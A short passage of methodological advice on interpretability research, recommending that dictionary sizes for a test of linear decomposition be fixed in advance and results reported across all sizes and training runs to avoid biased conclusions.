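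Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In a test of linear decomposition, choosing the size that gives the shortest formulas would bias the result towards a positive answer. It is safer to fix the sizes in advance, report results for all of them, and give the most weight to connections that recur across sizes and training runs.
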